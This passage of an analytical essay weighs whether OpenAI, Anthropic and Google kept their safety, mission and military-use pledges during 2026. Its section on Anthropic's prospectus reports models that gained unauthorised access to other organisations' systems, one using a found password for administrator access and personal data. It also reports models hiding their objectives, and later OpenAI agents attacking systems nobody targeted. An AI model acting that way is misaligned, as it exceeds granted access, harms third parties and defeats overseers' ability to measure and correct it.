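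On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman mentions neither the Charter nor the promise to assist a rival. The closest he comes is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could be valuable, and a joint pause would also require a sacrifice. But companies that pause together can go back to competing afterwards, whereas the Charter requires OpenAI to stop competing altogether.

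OpenAI's Charter was still on its website in June 2026, with the promise to step aside intact. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, therefore went further than the evidence supports in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports that OpenAI said the new principles do not replace the Charter. The site is a weak source, but its account fits what was on OpenAI's website. The legal scholar Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, still quoted the Charter in November 2026 as OpenAI's statement of its duty to humanity.

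The attorneys general made publishing the Charter a condition of the conversion, so OpenAI also has a reason to leave it up whether or not it means to keep the promise. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the promise isn't in the new company's certificate of incorporation, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

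OpenAI could make a respectable case for withdrawing the promise. It was a small laboratory in 2018, and Altman now calls it "a much larger force in the world". He also argues that a handful of companies should not control superintelligence. In a blog post that month, which Desmarais quotes, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said that the only solution was for no one to have the ring. This view is a reason to be wary of a plan to unite the leading laboratories behind one project.

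But Altman doesn't give this, or anything else, as a reason for leaving the promise out. In the same document he pledges to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", and the omission is a poor start to keeping that pledge. On the revision test, it is closer to quiet reinterpretation than to open withdrawal, though OpenAI could still correct this by saying plainly whether the promise stands.

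Nobody can show that OpenAI has broken the promise. By early 2025 Altman was saying that AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term that ends in January 2029. If that forecast is right, then by January 2027 at the latest some developer will have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. But the promise applies only if that developer is a careful rival that would get there before OpenAI. OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, so it will never have to act if it always believes that it is ahead of the others or more careful than they are.

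Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a safety-conscious rival. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced a more powerful model, OpenAI told investors that its computing capacity gave it a key advantage. Any company raising money would talk like this, and it breaks no promise. But OpenAI's view of competition seems to have changed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that from a commercial perspective competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so they still recognize the danger of a race.

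If a company meant to keep the promise, we would expect it to prepare. It could publish its criteria for judging a rival, or let an outsider judge. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose any information about how it would carry out the promise.

### What Brockman wrote in his journal

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left, and later founded a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. His lawyers had already obtained Brockman's private journal. Journals are among the most reliable private records, because their writers usually have nobody to impress, but the lawyers chose which entries to emphasise.

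Brockman's most damaging entries date from 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company and quarrelling with Musk over his terms. Brockman asked himself what it would take to get him to $1 billion. He calls this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" in a passage that 3DTested's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* reproduces at greater length. He adds that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Elsewhere he predicts "a very nasty fight" over becoming a for-profit, and writes that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him.

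Brockman also recorded moral doubts. He wrote that Sutskever felt they should not kick Musk out and should try to make the nonprofit work, and that it would be wrong to "steal" the nonprofit. Musk's side emphasized the last remark. According to Lopatto's (2026) live notes, Brockman linked the entry in court to a discussion about removing Musk from the board. He and Sutskever had decided against it because it felt wrong personally, although it felt right for the mission.

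OpenAI argues that Musk took snippets out of context. *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) sets one of his court filings beside a longer record of what he said in 2017, including talk of moving from a nonprofit to an ordinary company or a public-benefit one. This is a good answer to Musk, who can hardly complain that others considered what he was considering himself, but a weaker one to the public, because it shows only that both sides were thinking about leaving the nonprofit form.

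Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer asked why he had not donated most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that the lawyer also brought up $100,000 that Brockman had not donated to OpenAI, and asked several times whether he was "morally bankrupt". Brockman said he didn't think so. He also said he thought the nonprofit mission had given OpenAI the "moral high ground" over competitors such as Google DeepMind. If so, OpenAI had a competitive reason to proclaim the mission whether or not its leaders believed in it.

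These passages from Brockman's journal show that he was thinking about his own fortune while he helped decide what legal form would best serve humanity. But the journal doesn't read as if he thought the mission was a fraud, since a liar would have had little reason to worry in private about stealing the nonprofit. The passages also don't show him treating the need for capital as a pretext, and the admission of dishonesty concerns Musk, not the public. A sincere founder might have written the same things, because someone can believe in his work and also want to be rich. Niebuhr would expect this mixture of motives, and Brockman seems to have been more aware of it than most.

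On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits, so the court did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI had argued that any harm took place before certain dates in 2021 and 2022, which differed for each claim. Most defendants would use such a defence if they had it, so using it is no evidence of whether they could have won on the merits.

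Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, The American Bazaar reported. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Winning on the time limits would only reopen the case. Musk stands to gain if OpenAI falters, which is a reason to rely more on the documents than on his account of them, though it doesn't make his accusation false.

### Whether the mission needed the money

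OpenAI's main defence is that it could not have pursued its mission on donations. It makes this case most fully in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. The founders expected to need a lot of money and thought donors would provide it. Then researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere found that progress depended above all on computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 (2018). Rivals with no charitable mission were spending billions and hiring the best researchers. OpenAI argues that if it had remained a pure charity, these rivals would have overtaken it, and its good intentions would have had no influence on how anyone built AGI.

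The argument that OpenAI could not raise enough money as a nonprofit is largely right. Its founding donors pledged $1 billion, but it raised only $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit. In 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors in one round, about fifty times as much. Even the full $1 billion would not have kept OpenAI competitive for long, since Google planned to spend up to $75 billion in 2025 and Meta up to $65 billion, largely on AI. Even Musk, who later sued OpenAI, wrote in a January 2018 email that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Altman recalled in 2023 that they had "tried and failed enough" to raise the money as a nonprofit.

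The argument also assumes that OpenAI had to be among the leaders to do any good. OpenAI says in its Charter that policy work and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". That may be true, but it is also what a group of ambitious researchers would most like to believe. OpenAI allows for another route in the same Charter, where it says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to succeed. A laboratory that could not afford the race could have studied other companies' models or developed safety methods for everyone to use. OpenAI might have had little influence that way, but there is no way to know.

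Even if OpenAI needed the capital, it may not have needed every change it made to get it. We would expect a company to give up as little as it can if it accepts investors' terms reluctantly, and to give up more if the need for capital is a convenient reason. The December 2024 proposal offers a rough test. It would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, and OpenAI explained it under the title "Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission". After the attorneys general objected, OpenAI kept a form of that control, and investors still paid. The Machine Herald reports that the funding round that closed around the start of April 2026 raised a record $122 billion. OpenAI seems to have been ready to give up more control than its investors required.

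OpenAI can reply that the control it kept is looser than before, and that investors might have refused the old kind. It has some evidence for this. In the letter, it says that many potential investors declined to take part in recent rounds because the structure didn't offer ordinary shares. Gioino explains that the $6.6 billion would have turned into debt unless OpenAI restructured. But OpenAI created some of this pressure itself by agreeing to that condition before either attorney general had approved a conversion, and it then cited such conditions as a reason to convert.

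The need for capital also explains payments to investors better than it explains the founders' shares. OpenAI says it had to compete for talent, and Brockman could have earned a fortune elsewhere, since Musk was trying to recruit him and his colleagues to Tesla. Altman had planned to pay staff well from the start. In a 2015 email that Not For Private Gain quotes, he imagined that the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit while the staff got "startup-like compensation if it works". Still, Niebuhr's objection to the argument from useful service applies here, because OpenAI's need to pay people well doesn't show that it needed to pay one of them $30 billion.

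A need for money should also end at some point. Under the old cap, any returns beyond the investors' maximum were to go to the nonprofit. The new structure has no cap, though it gives the nonprofit a right to additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold. If OpenAI one day earns enough to pay for its own research, its leaders could bring back a limit on investors' returns or give the nonprofit more control. Leaders who had accepted investors only out of necessity would want to do this, though by then the investors would have to agree.

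It would also help to see OpenAI turn down money for its mission. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company ruled out a stock market listing that year and gave AI safety as the reason. A listing could have raised a great deal, and the delay may let Anthropic reach the market first, so the decision is some evidence of commitment to the mission. OpenAI has given up little, though, if private investors will supply the money in the meantime. If they won't, it has made a real sacrifice and shown that it can put off raising capital when it thinks safety requires it.

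## Anthropic's argument that a careful company should lead

When OpenAI put off its stock market listing, Anthropic went ahead with its own. It filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI and founded the company with several colleagues in 2021. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. He has nonetheless argued for building AI.

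### The argument in five steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out most of the argument, and Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, states its commercial side more bluntly. It has five steps:

1. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so somebody will build it whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Powerful AI is dangerous, but how dangerous it is depends on how its developers build it.
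3. It is therefore better if people who take the danger seriously are among the builders.
4. Those people can influence the rest of the industry only if their own models are at the frontier.
5. Staying at the frontier is very expensive, so a careful company has to make a lot of money.

Amodei hopes for what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and competition for staff gives them a reason to. Amodei asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concludes that a company run this way makes the world safer than it would be without it.

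The third step combines two of Niebuhr's defences. The right builder needs superior ability, because a careful company with a mediocre model has no influence, and superior virtue, because it has to care more than its rivals. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentator who thinks Anthropic's safety justifications work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications". In the commentator's account, people at the company believe that only they take superintelligence seriously, and so only they worry about it enough, and this belief excuses one decision after another. Niebuhr described the privileged classes in much the same way.

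Still, Amodei argues that the world is safer if Anthropic leads, not that Anthropic deserves to lead in the way Niebuhr's manufacturers thought they deserved their wealth. His claim is about consequences, and other people can check much of it without knowing his motives.

### Which steps can be checked

The first step is largely factual. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei writes that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anyone can check this by comparing release dates and test scores. If he is right, Anthropic could not prevent powerful AI by closing down. But every company in the race can say the same about itself, and together they make the premise true by staying in the race.

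The second step is harder to check. Amodei says that with the right choices we can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that he has to, because nothing else would justify the strategy. Whether the risks can be made that small is probably the most important disagreement between Anthropic and the critics who share its fears. Who builds AI matters a lot if careful engineering can make it safe, but being the most careful of several builders may not help much if nobody yet knows how to control a system much cleverer than its makers. Evidence from today's models doesn't settle which is true.

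Outsiders can test whether Anthropic is more careful by comparing companies' security, testing and accidents. Anthropic's own record is mixed. The company disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

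Some evidence supports the claim about influence. In 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy on catastrophic risks from its models, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. Governments were also pressing for such policies, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Anthropic also doesn't seem to need to lead to have this influence. Amodei grants in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. So, as Mowshowitz concludes, Anthropic could pursue it from second place.

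The prospectus mentions computing commitments of about $750 billion, some of which require minimum payments regardless of demand. No charity could pay that, but Anthropic chose to sign these contracts, and they now give it a reason to keep growing even if it comes to think that growth is unwise. Its need for money is real, but it created part of that need itself, as OpenAI did through its agreements with its investors.

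The argument also depends on a premise that is missing from the list. A careful company that joins a race makes the race faster, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if an ordinary company leads and 10% if a careful one does. A careful company now enters, with a one-in-three chance of leading:

risk = 1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 20% ≈ 17%

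That is an improvement on 20%. But suppose the extra competition leaves everybody less time for safety work, and this raises both risks by a fifth, to 12% and 24%:

risk = 1/3 × 12% + 2/3 × 24% = 20%

The benefit is gone, even though the careful company is still twice as safe as its rivals. I made up these numbers to illustrate the problem, and the real ones may favour Anthropic, especially if its example also makes its rivals safer. But Anthropic could be right that it is careful and still be wrong that its existence makes the world better off.

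### The promise to pause

Anthropic has changed its stated purpose much less than OpenAI. Willison looked at its certificates of incorporation, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the purpose was to develop AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions use "for the long term benefit of humanity", as does the prospectus. The newer wording is vaguer, but it would be hard to prove that anyone had violated either version.

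The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was much more precise. It sorted AI models into levels by how much harm they could do and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind. It foresaw an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. This promise gave the third step of the argument some substance, because it specified one way a careful company would act differently from a careless one.

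In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause unilaterally. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and much of the stricter material is now in the second category. Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of its safety goals.

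Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped and that no company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. The first reason is the careful-leader argument, which Anthropic used in 2023 to justify building AI under a promise to stop and in 2026 to justify removing that promise.

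*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which a group of academics, activists and technology executives published around the time of the share offering, accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". But Anthropic didn't make this revision quietly, since it published the new text and its reasons. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If Anthropic's example led 11 companies to adopt such policies, it might also lead some of those companies to abandon them.

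Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause, so it does better on the revision test than OpenAI, which has stayed silent about its promise to assist a rival. Anthropic's reasons are less impressive. It already had rivals in 2023, and anybody could have foreseen that they might not stop when it did. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing means falling behind, which is exactly when Anthropic has decided it can't be expected to pause. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the change as a company turning "its own broken word into a fact about the industry", though the blogger says he can't prove that this was the intent.

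Some critics also say that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and then released models they described as the most capable available. Such an impression is much harder to verify than a published policy, because the two sides can remember it differently.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is therefore a useful check on its leaders' essays and interviews. The filing is also a public document, but its readers want to know about their investment rather than the company's benefit to humanity.

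The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the filing Meta made when it went public. Lawyers list every danger they can think of so that nobody can later complain that they weren't told, so length alone is not a sign of candour. On extinction, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by others that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers lack appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage at length. The passage reads as a report of unnamed people's worries, and a reader would hardly guess from it that the chief executive has put the chance at 10% or more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound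 as normal as possible.

Anthropic is franker elsewhere. It concedes that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have got around them. It says that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. It also says that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". In his November essay, Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. These admissions make that promise less reassuring, because Anthropic would have to judge safety using measurements that it says may become less reliable.

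Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that the prospectus describes harms only as costs to Anthropic. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) proposes that the company file a second document on the risks to everyone else. This is a little unfair to the prospectus, since its purpose is to inform investors. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says that its reports so far describe the company's efforts but not the results.

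Anthropic presents safety to investors as both an asset and a cost. On the cover of its prospectus, it describes its unusual legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. Amodei has long said he wants AI companies to compete on safety, which only makes sense if safety attracts customers and staff. Yet Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could cost it business. It adds that its success depends on having the best models, whose abilities may "advance more rapidly" than the measures to make them safe.

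None of this put investors off. An amendment of 2 November left the price and timing open, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares, raising about $79 billion for the company before fees. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

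### Slowing down together and slowing down alone

Anthropic's leaders had spent much of 2026 talking about slowing down. On 4 June the company published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on how far AI had taken over the work of developing AI, which argued that the world should keep the option of pausing. That evening, co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that he likened the situation to being in a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). Three days before the report came out, the company had confidentially filed the first draft of its prospectus. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing. Both documents must have taken a long time to prepare, so the timing is weak evidence of motive, but it does show that Anthropic was preparing to go public while arguing for the option of pausing.

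Anthropic supported a pause but would take part only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he didn't think this was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

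In September, Amodei (2026) used stronger language, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace" because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He committed Anthropic to taking one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have. Limits on the pace of development would need agreement across the industry, and then between governments.

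The prospectus is consistent with this. Mowshowitz reads it as telling investors that Anthropic will admit the evaluators but won't slow down on its own. He also reads it as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, the process that Amodei says companies must pursue "very carefully, if at all". So the company gave the public and investors the same conditional promise about slowing down, but with a different emphasis.

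Tech Trenches objects that a pledge to slow down only if everyone else does "never has to be kept", since somebody will always refuse. But countries make arms-control treaties on the same terms, and nobody thinks a government that won't disarm alone must be insincere about disarmament. A better question is what Anthropic does to get others to slow down. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to be fatal, presses this question in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). He isn't certain that it's wrong to build a dangerous technology more safely than competitors do, but he thinks anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary.

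A joint slowdown would also hurt Anthropic less than it seems to. Amodei writes that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everybody slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning at the time. Calling for a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence on the conflict test.

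The call carried a legal risk. Less than a week after Amodei's September essay, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had already written that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's help. The suit gives some support to only half of his position, because antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals but doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone.

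On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models.

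The delay is better evidence of sincerity than the essays are, because no rival had agreed to match it. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the six-week delay is half of it. This evidence should be discounted somewhat, because a stolen model would also be a commercial disaster, so some of the delay served the company's interest. Outsiders also don't know what the schedule would otherwise have been, although the embedded evaluators may be able to find out. And Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the share offering, when the company had already raised the money. Even so, the companies that signed the Business Roundtable's statement told their investors that nothing would change, and little did, while Anthropic slowed down slightly after telling its investors that it would not do so by itself.

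### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful, and therefore valuable. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Its signatories include Soares, who fears that AI will kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for building it faster, so the two can hardly agree on whether the warnings are true. Several signatories also run AI companies, so Niebuhr's suspicion of interested parties applies to them too.

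Anthropic can reply that its warnings cause it trouble. In its prospectus, the company tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and executives' words have been used this way in the antitrust suit. Warnings also invite regulation and frighten some customers. But companies advertise even though it costs them money, so these drawbacks don't show that Anthropic loses overall by warning. To settle that, we would need to know whether the warnings cost Anthropic more than they earn it, which nobody has measured.

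Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, five years before he had a company to promote, so he probably didn't invent his warnings for the money, although he may repeat them more often now that doing so pays.

A company may prefer to give warnings that flatter its product, such as that its technology may become powerful enough to threaten humanity. Anthropic's prospectus contains that warning, but it also contains the unflattering one that people have got around its safeguards. Chakravorti notes that the filing mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and doesn't mention workers losing their skills. These harms are less dramatic, but customers may already be suffering them, so a company selling AI would have reason to leave them out. His examples of what is missing include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic material for OpenAI, and his argument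 would be stronger if they had more to do with Anthropic.

An interview from September doesn't fit the theory that warnings of catastrophe are a sales pitch. Anderson Cooper, the American television journalist, asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If the warnings were meant to sell AI models, he had every reason to repeat them here. He seems instead to have treated the question as a danger to the company. Soares criticizes the evasion itself, and he has a point, because a 10% chance of killing everybody is very high. The episode suggests that Anthropic adjusts how strongly it warns to suit the audience, which is a milder charge than inventing the danger and a better supported one.

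### What a confession is worth

Niebuhr thought that dominant groups deny any conflict between their interest and the general good, but some of Anthropic's founders admit that the two can conflict. At the Vatican in May 2026, Christopher Olah said that AI companies work under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had gone further and named AI companies themselves as one of the risks of powerful AI.

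This admission counts in their favour. The president of a railway in Niebuhr's day did not tell an audience of churchmen that railways were a danger to the public. People who can describe their own temptation are better placed to resist it than people who can't see it. Elster's point about public principles also applies, because critics can quote the admission. Amodei has said that AI companies are a risk, so he can't easily dismiss a proposal to control his own company as absurd.

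But a confession can also protect the person who makes it. We tend to trust people who admit their bias, and may then check them less. An admission about "AI companies" spreads the fault over a whole industry, so no one has to answer for anything specific. The admission can even become a new claim to superior virtue, if the company that admits its temptations looks better than those that don't. Niebuhr, who knew this problem from the church, warned in *The Nature and Destiny of Man* that people can take pride even in recognizing that they are sinners.

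He did not conclude that confession is worthless, because real contrition means giving up some of the pretension. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has navigated the tension between leading and accelerating "imperfectly" and has "made many mistakes", and in the same sentence he concludes that the company's record "validates the overall strategy". He doesn't say there what the mistakes were, and because he treats the strategy as confirmed, his admission gives up little of the pretension.

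In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026), who was at Anthropic about three years earlier, describes a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him there and that he now finds all over the San Francisco Bay Area. One man's memory is weak evidence about a company, but it fits Niebuhr's account of anxiety fairly closely, because the same work at a frontier AI company offers safety from the danger from AI, control over that danger and a fortune.

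Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei is sincere and concludes that, if commercial incentives can corrupt good intentions, well-meaning people with such incentives should not supervise themselves. He objects that evaluators with desks at Anthropic could end up like Arthur Andersen, the accountants who failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron, because only government compulsion makes such monitors effective. He also says that Amodei's worry "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

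Karpf is less convincing when he says Amodei simply wants the industry to regulate itself. In September Amodei had already called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he outlined a law that would make testing and speed limits compulsory. Asking for a law that would bind you is closer to contrition than an admission in a speech is, provided the law would stop you from doing something you want to do. Anthropic's founders have been more cautious about sharing control inside the company, where they kept 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

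A specific confession would be more persuasive than a general one. Anthropic could name a decision in which it compromised safety under commercial pressure, and say what it would do differently. Its lawyers would probably advise against it, and a company with $1.5 trillion of other people's money at stake may have little hope of the forgiveness that Niebuhr thought made contrition possible.

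## Military contracts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude, the company's AI model, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI and Google have since agreed to terms like the ones Anthropic rejected. The three companies are unusually easy to compare because they faced much the same demand from the same customer. Anthropic also went to court, so there are sworn statements about how the refusal hurt the company.

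### Google's pledge and its removal

Google once made a broader promise than Anthropic's. It had been working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and that dozens resigned in May. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of principles. According to *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (AFP, 2018), Google would not use AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", but would still help the military with cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

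*Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (Coldewey, 2018) quotes Pichai calling the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* points out that Pichai didn't specify how anyone would hold Google to them.

Google was already losing staff over Maven, so it had a practical reason to give up the project, even though doing so looks like a sacrifice for principle. The episode is better evidence of the employees' convictions, and of their power at the time, than of management's convictions.

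In February 2025 Google removed its promise about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Niebuhr thought the defence privileged groups liked best was that they guard peace and order. Google's argument is a defence of this kind, and it may be correct. But it doesn't explain the timing very well, because China had announced in 2017, a year before Google made the pledge, that it planned to lead the world in AI.

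Google's employees had lost influence in the meantime. For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed a former employee who had resigned over Maven. She said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees could have used to organise.

On the revision test, Google falls between open withdrawal and quiet reinterpretation. It published the new text and gave reasons for updating the principles in general, but the two executives didn't say what had been wrong with the promise about weapons.

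### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic willingly supplied the military. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists some of the uses Anthropic allowed by January 2026, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its remaining restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most but insisted on keeping two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

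Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objects to surveillance on principle and to autonomous weapons on engineering grounds. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these into a picture of anybody's life, which he thinks is incompatible with democratic values. He judges today's models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, but he says such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic offered to help make them more reliable. His objection to the weapons would therefore no longer apply if the technology and its oversight improved enough.

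The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, answered that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, the dispute was about who decides how the military may use AI. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that the military cannot plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

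That argument has some force. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights, and Niebuhr would distrust any company that appointed itself the guardian of democracy. A Pentagon official also said Anthropic had told him the military would need to call the company in real time to get an exception. But Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a company that declines to sell has much less power over its customer than one that insists on remaining the supplier.

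| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. He threatens to label it a supply chain risk, or to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses in public |
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the label and tells military contractors to end all business with the company |
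| 3–4 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation, and Anthropic receives it |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California blocks the measures before her while the case continues |
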